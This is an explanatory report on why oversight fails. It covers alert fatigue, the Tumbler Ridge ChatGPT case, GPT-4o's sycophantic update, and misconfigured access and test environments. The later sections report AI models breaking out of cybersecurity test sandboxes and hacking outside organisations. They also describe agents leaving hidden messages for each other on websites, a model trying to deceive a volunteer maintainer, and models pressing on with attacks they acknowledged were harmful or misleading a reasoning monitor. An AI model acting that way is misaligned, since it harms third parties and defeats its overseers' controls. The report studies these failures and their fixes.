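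*Alert fatigue* is the tendency to disregard warnings after receiving too many. Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and doctors can usually override the warnings. *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. It used James Reason's account of accidents to interpret the results, and traced many overrides to conditions such as unclear alerts and software that warned too often.

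Overriding an alert is often the right decision. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji, Slight and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts at a large American academic health centre. Clinicians overrode just over half of them. The researchers checked a sample of the overrides against patients' records and judged about 53% appropriate, ranging from 12% for kidney-function warnings to 92% for allergy warnings. A high override rate therefore shows that alerts are not changing decisions, but someone has to check individual cases to find out whether the decisions should have changed.

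It is less clear that people ignore warnings simply because they get tired. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system*, analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But acceptance didn't depend on how many patients they saw, and it didn't decline over time for newly introduced reminders. The study was observational, and patients who trigger many reminders tend to be sicker, so clinicians may have had good reasons to ignore some. Still, it suggests that removing repetitive alerts could help more than reducing general workload.

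These rates may not carry over to AI companies. Alerts interrupt doctors while they are treating patients, whereas reading alerts is a content reviewer's job. Reviewers may also get far more false alarms.

*Automation bias* is the opposite problem, in which people trust a machine's output too much. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% on the same events for students without it. Students with the aid also followed wrong recommendations that contradicted their training and other, fully reliable instruments.

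Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms using suggestions from a supposed AI system, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The experiment used far more wrong suggestions than a good product would make, so it shows how people respond to a wrong suggestion but is little guide to how often patients would be harmed.

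The same reviewer of flagged conversations can trust the detection software too little in some cases and too much in others. Thousands of false alarms encourage the reviewer to dismiss alerts quickly, while a low risk score or the absence of a flag can make a dangerous conversation look safe. Reducing the number of alerts helps with the first problem but may worsen the second, because people have more reason to trust a detector that is usually right.

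### What a reviewer needs

Lawmakers and companies often propose *human oversight* as the remedy for an AI system's mistakes. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary to reduce its risks. They judge its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. By that standard, having an employee look at each output isn't enough to make a company's oversight effective.

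Their framework sets three conditions for monitoring. The relevant signs have to be available, and the overseer has to notice them and interpret them correctly. For intervention, the overseer has to be able to act, which takes skill, authority and willingness, and a suitable action has to exist at an acceptable cost. Most of this comes down to information, competence, authority and time, and the EU AI Act covers these unevenly:

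| What the reviewer needs | In the framework | In the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Signs of trouble that arrive in time and are not hidden or scattered across systems | Article 14: people must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it and interpret its output |
| Competence | Enough skill and training to recognise the signs and intervene | Article 26: deployers must choose people with the necessary competence and training |
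| Authority | Permission to intervene and clear responsibility for doing so | Article 26: those people must have the necessary authority |
| Time | Enough time and resources for the task | No minimum time per case and no limit on the number of cases |

Article 14 mainly requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to choose the overseers and give them the necessary support, which a court could read as including time. But a deployer could appoint a well-trained person with full authority, send them 500 cases a day, and argue that it had met both articles.

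Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that this focus on providers neglects design and working conditions as causes of the bias, and that the duty to enable awareness will be hard to enforce. This criticism seems right, because an overworked reviewer who knows about automation bias still lacks the time to check outputs. Employers control the workload and the performance targets, and Gaube and colleagues warn that targets which reward quick acceptance of AI outputs can undermine oversight.

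These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Even then, Article 14 would probably not cover the staff who review ChatGPT conversations, because the Act does not usually class general-purpose chatbots as high-risk.

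The framework still needs testing. Gaube and colleagues developed it from a research seminar and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, writing down who was responsible for what showed that two official overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Finding this before launch is useful, but the exercise did not measure whether companies that follow the framework prevent more harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for some systems, such as those made of many interacting AI agents.

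### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in British Columbia, Canada, described scenarios involving gun violence over several days. OpenAI's automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police, because it found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. This is the company's own account, from a letter its vice president of global policy sent to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026).

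What happened inside the company is less certain. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real-world violence and urged company leaders to alert Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. The newspaper's sources for the debate were unnamed people familiar with the matter.

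The ban did not keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but the company discovered this user's second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old user killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. The victims were the shooter's mother and 11-year-old brother, at home, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school. At least 25 other people were injured, and the shooter died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after learning of the attack.

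Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa later that month. In a letter after the meeting, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun changing its criteria several months earlier, with advice from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria allow a referral even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that under them OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. The company also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use. DW reported that in April chief executive Sam Altman apologised for not alerting the police.

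On 21 September 2026, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, announced that the province had sued OpenAI in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that OpenAI's review team recommended telling the RCMP, that management rejected the advice, and that one telephone call could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these claims. In a brief statement, OpenAI expressed sympathy and promised to work with governments and police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of claims by victims and their families, arguing that those cases belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are.

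If the trained review team recommended a referral and management refused, as the lawsuit claims, the company overruled the people it had appointed to make that judgement. If a dozen employees disagreed and the leaders settled the argument, as the newspaper reported, the decision may still have been wrong, but it is harder to call it a refusal to listen. Internal emails and meeting notes would show who recommended what, and the chat history, which OpenAI declined to give the province, would show how alarming the messages were.

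On either account, most of the warning process worked. The software produced a signal, reviewers received it, and at least some employees interpreted it in a way that later events supported. The company also imposed a ban, which addresses misuse of the chatbot but does little about a danger outside it. If the reviewers applied the criteria correctly, the failure lay mainly in the criteria, which Reason would call a latent condition. OpenAI's statement that its new rules would lead to a referral supports this reading, although the company made that judgement after it knew the outcome.

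A call to the police might not have prevented the attack. According to The Wall Street Journal, local police already knew the shooter, had visited the home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. Another warning might have added little, or it might have led the police to take the earlier ones more seriously. OpenAI's reviewers presumably didn't know about the police visits, and the police didn't know about the messages. A warning that looks ambiguous to each organisation can look much worse when their records are combined. This is a good argument for sharing borderline cases, provided that the police have someone who can assess them.

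It is also unclear whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, what the company did about it. Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*, interviewed Mark Follman, a *Mother Jones* journalist who had reviewed significant portions of the chat history. Follman had asked OpenAI both questions, and it declined to answer. Either the detector failed to flag the account and needs fixing, or the company missed a second chance to act.

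### The argument for a high threshold

OpenAI told the newspaper that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause people and their families. This concern has some merit, because even accurate reviewers would refer many harmless users to the police. In the illustration above, suppose that reviewers had time to read all 10,095 alerts and judged 99% of both the dangerous and the harmless ones correctly. They would pass on about 94 dangerous users and 100 harmless ones, so more than half of the police visits would be to people who had planned nothing. Some of those people would be novelists, and some would be in a mental health crisis, when an armed officer at the door can be dangerous. Reviewers would probably make more mistakes than this, because they read the same words that triggered the false alerts.

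*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) makes the broader case against lower thresholds. Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, argues that a duty to report suspicious conversations would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same logic would presumably apply to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. Other experts interviewed for BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* also urged Canada to be cautious about forcing companies to report disturbing but legal content.

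In 2025, OpenAI disclosed that a small team reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others, and that the company may refer imminent threats to the police. Al-Sibai reports in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* that many people reacted angrily. If people with violent thoughts stop confiding in a chatbot, the company detects fewer threats and loses the chance to direct those people to help.

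A simple calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Let $B$ be the benefit of referring a user who is dangerous and $C$ the cost of referring one who is not. A referral is worthwhile if the probability of danger is above

$$p^* = \frac{C}{B + C}$$

If a justified referral does 1,000 times as much good as a needless one does harm, the threshold is about 0.1%. The average unreviewed alert in the illustration, at 0.94%, is well above that, so under this formula the company should send the police all 10,095 alerts. That is absurd, because no police force could follow up that many, and the real threats would get lost again. The formula treats the harm from each referral as fixed, when it rises as the police become overloaded. It also leaves out the effect of surveillance on everyone else. If the police can prevent only one in ten of the attacks they hear about, $B$ falls to 100 times $C$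 and the threshold rises to about 1%.

After a competent review, though, the probability in the illustration is close to 50%, far above either threshold. So the arithmetic supports careful review before any referral, but not waiting until a user names a target, a weapon and a date. OpenAI's current criteria seem closer to the right balance than those it used in June 2025, if its reviewers are good enough and have enough time, which outsiders cannot tell.

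Geist's proposal would help with that. He wants companies to publish their escalation standards and yearly totals of their disclosures to police. If the standards turn out to be too strict, governments could develop uniform ones. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports that the company sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026 and received 28 emergency requests for user data from governments. The page gives no total for the users the company referred to police over possible violence. Judging the threshold would require both that total and a police count of how many referrals turned out to be serious.

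### When good metrics outweighed the testers

Warnings about a company's own product can fail in a similar way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, along with safety tests that could block a launch but mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Experts also talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". A small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

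The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related issues, such as emotional reliance, but its launch process had no test for flattery. It had to choose between favourable test results and a few testers' vague unease, and it launched the update.

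The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as OpenAI expected. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a roughly 24-hour rollback to the previous version. It later called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that it should have paid closer attention to the testers.

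The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour more agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also use those ratings, along with other measures of user preference. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on such tests, so they were badly suited to catching this fault. Expert testing was the only check that had picked up a sign of trouble, but the testers had no figures to weigh against the other results.

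OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for flattery and, for some launches, a trial phase with volunteers. The promise to take testers' unease seriously gives them a kind of authority they had lacked. But a tester who objects to every launch would soon be as easy to ignore as an oversensitive detector, and OpenAI does not say how often testers felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine.

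To learn how often testers' vague unease is justified, a company can record each tester's reservations before a launch and check a month later which ones users confirmed. If the unease is justified in one launch out of three, it is worth a week's delay to investigate. At one in fifty, the company should probably ask its testers for something more specific before it holds back a release.

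## Access permissions and test environments that were set up wrongly

*Access control* is the set of rules on who may do what in a computer system. Software enforces these rules, so unlike warnings, they don't need someone to act on them. The weak point is that people may choose the wrong rules. A *misconfiguration* is a setting that gives a person or program more access than intended, even though the software works as designed.

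### How permissions grow

A permission lets a person or program perform an action, such as reading or deleting, on a particular resource. Companies usually bundle permissions into roles, such as "billing engineer", and assign people and programs to those roles. The main rule for granting permissions is the principle of *least privilege*, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. Under this principle, every person and program should have only the access needed for the job.

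In most companies, unnecessary access accumulates over time. Folders inherit permissions, so someone who can edit a folder can usually edit every folder that colleagues later create inside it. Administrators grant extra access for urgent repairs and forget to revoke it. When people change roles, their new manager requests the access they now need but doesn't ask anyone to remove their old access.

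Suppose each job at a company needs 20 permissions, five of which are the same for every job. An engineer who has held four jobs and kept the permissions from each has 5 + 4 × 15 = 65 permissions but needs only 20. If the engineer then starts an AI agent under the same account for a task that needs three permissions, the agent has 62 more than it needs.

Excess permissions can last for years because they don't interfere with anyone's work. Employees usually call the help desk only when they lack a permission they need.

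Outsiders seldom see a company's settings, so it is hard to say how common such errors are, and there seems to be no independent rate for AI companies. In 2023, the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency listed the ten network misconfigurations that their teams found most often in large organisations. The list includes poor separation of ordinary and administrator privileges, networks without internal barriers and too little internal monitoring. It does not give the share of organisations that make these errors.

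In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its model training environments for about a month and flagged over 10% of the environments for problems, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The problems ranged from tasks on which a model could cheat to broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share that was misconfigured may have been much smaller. Even a few misconfigurations can matter, because several had led the company to accidentally train some models on their own written reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide how it really reasons.

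### The AWS interruption and two leaks at Anthropic

In December 2025, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, was interrupted. The Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused the interruption while acting with an engineer's broad permissions, and that nobody else had needed to approve the change. Amazon published a rebuttal that blamed user error, specifically "misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It also called the event extremely limited, saying that it affected one service, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer enquired about it.

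The two accounts of the cause are largely compatible, because an overly broad role can allow an agent to make a harmful change. But they suggest different repairs. If the agent was the cause, the company should improve it, restrict it to making suggestions or keep it away from live systems. If the role was the cause, the company can keep the agent but should narrow the role's permissions for whoever uses it.

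An agent may be more likely than an engineer to cause damage with an overly broad role, though Amazon is right that a careless engineer with the same role could have done the same damage. If an agent makes ten times as many changes a day as an engineer and errs just as often per change, it will cause ten times as many accidents. An agent may also carry out a drastic change that an experienced engineer would hesitate over. A role that was tolerable for a person can therefore be too broad for an agent working in that person's name, and the obvious precaution is to give the agent a narrower role of its own.

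The fix Amazon describes is consistent with either account. Its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. It is unclear whether colleagues review who gets access or each change made with it. Reviewing access would catch a wrong role before anyone used it. Reviewing every change would also catch a bad command given under a correct role, but an agent could make more changes than reviewers have time to read.

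Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice in March 2026. A setting in its website's content management system made unpublished drafts publicly accessible, including one about an unreleased model. Days later, the company published the source code of its coding tool, Claude Code, in a routine software package. Anthropic attributed both accidents to human error. An employee could have caught each mistake by checking what outsiders could see, in the first case by requesting the drafts without logging in and in the second by listing the files in the finished package.

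### Machines that everyone believed were offline

A wrong setting is more dangerous when the program on the machine has instructions to break into something, as in a capture-the-flag challenge, a common test of a model's hacking ability. The tester hides a piece of data, the flag, on a simulated network and tells the model to retrieve it. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that come with public models to measure what the model can do without them. The isolation of the test network must then prevent the harm those safeguards would have prevented.

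On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that three Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests that were meant to be isolated from it, and had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Irregular, a startup that tests models for several AI companies, had built the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that neither knew the machines were connected.

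It is not clear from the report which company was supposed to check that the machines were offline. Anthropic writes that it would have helped to carefully validate every route to the internet before the tests and to watch the logs live, and that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly. It also writes that it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a good attitude for fixing things, but it does not show whether anyone had agreed in advance who would do the check, and each company may have left it to the other.

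Someone could have tested the isolation end to end in seconds by trying to open a public web page from the test machine.

Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. Its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during a test with Irregular and exploited a weakness in another organisation's service. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", according to Shepparton News' *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. It is unclear how long this breach went unnoticed.

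Hiring a contractor does not settle who is responsible. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked about Meta's own containment and real-time detection, and about how it authorises weaker safeguards during tests. Irregular, the contractor, could not have authorised weaker safeguards alone, since only the developer can hand over a model with its safeguards reduced.

Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model also got out through Irregular's tests, separately from the better-known OpenAI case described below. Irregular, whose side is known mainly from short statements to journalists, stressed that there had been no "sandbox escape" (a *sandbox* is an isolated environment for running untrusted programs) and that it had no open issues. The denial of an escape is narrowly accurate, because a model does not need to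 escape from an environment that is already open. Three large developers relied on Irregular's settings, so one mistake defeated all their tests at once.

### How long detection took

Anthropic found its three incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed one of its own. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models had broken out of a test environment. On 23 July, Anthropic began searching its own records and stopped all cybersecurity tests, and by the next day it had identified the incidents. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's records for about three months. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic had not yet been able to contact the third.

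The search, which used AI agents to go through 141,006 test runs, was also incomplete. It missed a set of records from runs that turned out to have internet access too. In a later and fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) describes finding a fourth incident in those records while collecting them for METR, which it had asked to investigate. The incident dated from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records of all kinds. Software flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

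Spot checks were unlikely to find these cases. Anthropic writes that it did monitor some high-risk tests, including live, but generally reviewed only a sample of the records after the fact. The four incidents involved seven runs. If a reviewer picks a random fraction $f$ of all runs, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the seven is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^7$$

The chance is about 7% with a 1% sample and about 52% with a 10% sample, and the reviewer would still have to recognise the problem. Looking for the open connection is much easier, because every run in a wrongly configured environment has it, including the many in which the model does nothing unusual with it.

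| Tests | Was internet access intended? | First known activity | Discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, in environments built by Irregular | No | January 2026 | 24 July for three incidents, August for the fourth | A search of old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| OpenAI, in its own environment | No | Internet access on 26 May, Hugging Face's systems from 11 July | 19 July | A security alert about unusual use of credentials |
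| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | 25 July | 28 July | General security monitoring |

### OpenAI's unknown flaw

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models under test got out of a sandbox that the company had tested and validated. The sandbox deliberately allowed one connection, to an internal service from which models could install software. That service had flaws that nobody at OpenAI knew about, and the models used them to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's systems.

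A check before the run would probably have found nothing wrong, because the settings were as intended and the flaws were new. Under the earlier classification, the opening was a design fault, and what followed was largely an organisational failure.

In late May, an internal team saw that an agent had internet access it should not have had. Heavy activity by the agents made the installation service fail on 4 July, and the company opened a security incident the next day. The people leading that response did not know what the internal team had seen in May. They repaired and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had found a new way out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

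Hugging Face publicly disclosed a break-in on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. On 19 July, a security alert made OpenAI aware of unusual activity involving credentials for the installation service, and OpenAI connected this activity to the break-in on 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) concludes that the company's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test.

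OpenAI had monitoring software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and it used this on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents. It did not use the software on these tests, where monitoring was most needed because safeguards were reduced. When OpenAI later ran the current version on the records, it found that the software would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the software with the incident in mind.

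OpenAI was still finding related activity weeks later. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* cites a Reuters report that the company's agents had used ten more websites to leave messages for each other. The activity resembled spam more than hacking, and OpenAI said it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face case.

### AISI's deliberate choice

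The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave models internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of one challenge with seven models. In ten runs, a model went beyond the task and took actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs of Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, the model tried to deceive a volunteer who maintains public software, but the volunteer refused to cooperate. AISI found no resulting harm.

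AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models, and writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. The error was this old decision, a latent condition in Reason's sense. The settings matched the plan, so comparing the two would not have revealed it.

The instructions also contained smaller mistakes. In some runs, an error implied that the challenge had no legitimate solution, which may have encouraged the model to look for illegitimate ones. The instructions also did not forbid using the internet against outsiders, because AISI had not thought that necessary. But the model sometimes acted the same way when its instructions were correct.

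AISI found the activity within three days of its start and stopped all the runs about an hour after the alert. It was much faster than the other two organisations, but this was partly luck. Nobody was watching the test itself, and the alert came from general security monitoring that detected unusual outgoing data. A model with less conspicuous network traffic might have continued for longer.

### How far the models were at fault

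After the first disclosures, several security experts blamed the people who had built the test environments. One executive quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* called the incidents "preventable security mistakes" rather than "autonomous rebellion". Anthropic initially took a similar view, and in July described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of *alignment* (how reliably a model acts as its developers intend). The models had been told they were in a simulation, so it was arguably reasonable for them to treat what they found as part of it.

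In the later assessment, Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now also sees their behaviour as showing biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a tendency to keep working on the task even when this could do harm.

The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers restarted a model partway through an incident and changed what it saw. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown individual pieces of the evidence, without the rest of the record, were much more likely to recognise a real system than the model had been during the incident.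 This suggests that the evidence was clear enough to interpret correctly, and that something about the task distorted the model's interpretation.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company had agreed to take part. When researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often. An internal research model stopped on its own once it concluded that its environment was real. Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign, but the model carried on in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

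Researchers at AISI reached similar conclusions about their own case. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in models from other companies, which makes it hard to attribute to one contractor's mistake.

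OpenAI also partly blames its models' behaviour, including their habit of persisting with tasks that appear impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during such tests can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product.

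These experiments are limited because most took place in simulations, where a model is correct to say that its surroundings are simulated, and because the companies studied their own products. However, AISI's results do not depend on Anthropic's, and METR was to investigate Anthropic's incidents independently. The evidence is strong enough to conclude that configuration errors were not the only cause. In AISI's tests, 34 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 had the same open connection but no unsanctioned action, so the connection alone does not explain the unsanctioned actions.

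This still leaves the question of what to fix first. An incident of this kind requires both an open path and a model that misuses it:

$$P(\text{incident}) = P(\text{open path}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{open path})$$

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. If this carried over to real tests, the newer models would reduce the risk by just over 60%. A check that closed nine out of ten wrongly opened connections would reduce it by 90%, and the two together by about 96%. These figures are only illustrative, because the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour. But testers also know how to close a connection, whereas Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning.

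Even in the article explaining how the model's alignment had failed, AISI (2026) agrees that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. That is the right standard for a test meant to find out how a model behaves. Better behaviour matters more in ordinary use, where an agent often needs the internet to do its job, so nobody can simply disconnect it.

### Controls that would have caught each error

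No single control would have caught all of these errors:

| Error | Control most likely to have caught it | Why another control might have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A role at AWS allowed too much | A colleague's review of the access before use | Monitoring might have noticed only after the damage |
| Irregular's test machines were online | A block at the network boundary, or a connection test before the run | Spot checks of old records would rarely include an affected run |
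| A service that OpenAI's sandbox allowed had unknown flaws | Live monitoring | A check of the settings would have found them correct |
| AISI kept an outdated decision to allow internet access | Limits on which sites a model can reach, with live monitoring | A check against the plan would have found no discrepancy |

Enforcement at the network boundary means that equipment outside the test machine refuses all connections except those on a short list. This works regardless of the settings inside the machine or what the model has been told. Anthropic's instruction that there was no internet access only described the environment, and did so incorrectly. The company now asks the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". By default, the environment should permit only a connection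 to the model. Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

The boundary has to allow some exceptions, and every exception is a possible way out, as OpenAI's installation service was. OpenAI says it has since built its network controls so that one compromised service should not be enough to reach the internet. Cutting off access entirely is safer, and Irregular has done so until it has a new process for containing models, but this makes tests less realistic. A model that cannot download tools may look less capable in a test than it would be in an attacker's hands, and the developer might then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs. AISI chose a middle way and by October had paused its riskiest tests, tightened its internet controls and resumed most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment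 for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

An independent check before each run would catch the simplest errors. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation and to confirm that the task can be solved, since a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the test environment. Someone other than the builder should do the check, because builders tend to test what they remember setting up. With thousands of runs, software has to do most of the checking. It can try to reach an outside address and refuse to start the test if the connection succeeds. Nobody then has to remember who was responsible for the check, but someone still has to make sure it runs in every environment, including the contractor's.

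Live monitoring is the only one of these controls that can catch a flaw nobody knew about, but it must be able to stop the run as well as record it. Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The test therefore now stops by default when an overworked reviewer reaches no decision.

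Monitoring can also fail. Anthropic tested a new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, on its past incidents. The monitor caught all of them except the Mythos 5 case, where the model's claim that its surroundings were simulated misled it too. A monitor that also watches network traffic is harder to mislead, because a connection to an outside address is visible whatever the model writes about it. Human reviewers also sometimes dismissed accurate flags about Anthropic's training environments as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use.

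The fourth incident at Anthropic suggests that the check before a run should also include the stop command, which takes about as long to test as the internet connection. In that test, from January, the model accidentally made its target unreachable, so the task became impossible. It then tried to end the task with a command provided for the purpose. According to ITPro, the command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model went on to break into an outside system, stopping only when it had used up its budget.

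## Internal reviews and safety frameworks that exist on paper

AISI's approval of internet access had gone out of date. Many other organisations also depend on approvals, such as government departments that review AI tools before staff use them and developers that check new models against their own safety rules before release. These organisations can end up with *paper compliance*, which means they have the required policy, document or approval but not the practice it is supposed to guarantee.

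### What an approval needs

Suppose a government agency wants to use software to screen job applications. A useful approval has five parts:

1. A stated risk, for example that the software will reject qualified people.
2. A test of that risk. Staff run the software on 1,000 old applications from people whom recruiters judged qualified.
3. A threshold that the agency sets before anyone sees the results, such as wrongly rejecting no more than 5%.
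4. A person with the authority to refuse. If the software rejects 80 of the 1,000, this person sends it back.
5. A record of the result, the decision and the reasons, so that someone else can check them.

An approval can look complete and still be worthless. If the agency sets its threshold after seeing the 8% error rate, it can choose 10% and the software will pass. The test may also be too small. With 20 applications from qualified people, the 5% threshold allows one mistake, so software that wrongly rejects 8% of them on average would pass slightly more than half the time. With 1,000 applications, it would almost never pass. In both cases, the record would show that the agency had tested the software against a threshold.

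US federal agencies have to follow similar rules for "high-impact" AI, which can significantly affect people's rights or safety. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, operator training and monitoring for harm, among other things. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

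### Why organisations keep rules that change nothing

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why organisations comply only on paper. They argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because regulators, customers and other organisations expect them, whether or not they improve the work. Following every formal rule closely could interfere with the work, so organisations let daily practice drift from official policy and avoid inspecting the gap. They called this *decoupling*.

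In 2012, Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two forms of decoupling. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation has a policy but does not carry it out, like an agency that requires tests of its screening software and never runs them. In means–ends decoupling, people carry out the policy, but it does little to achieve its purpose, as when an agency tests every tool on only 20 applications.

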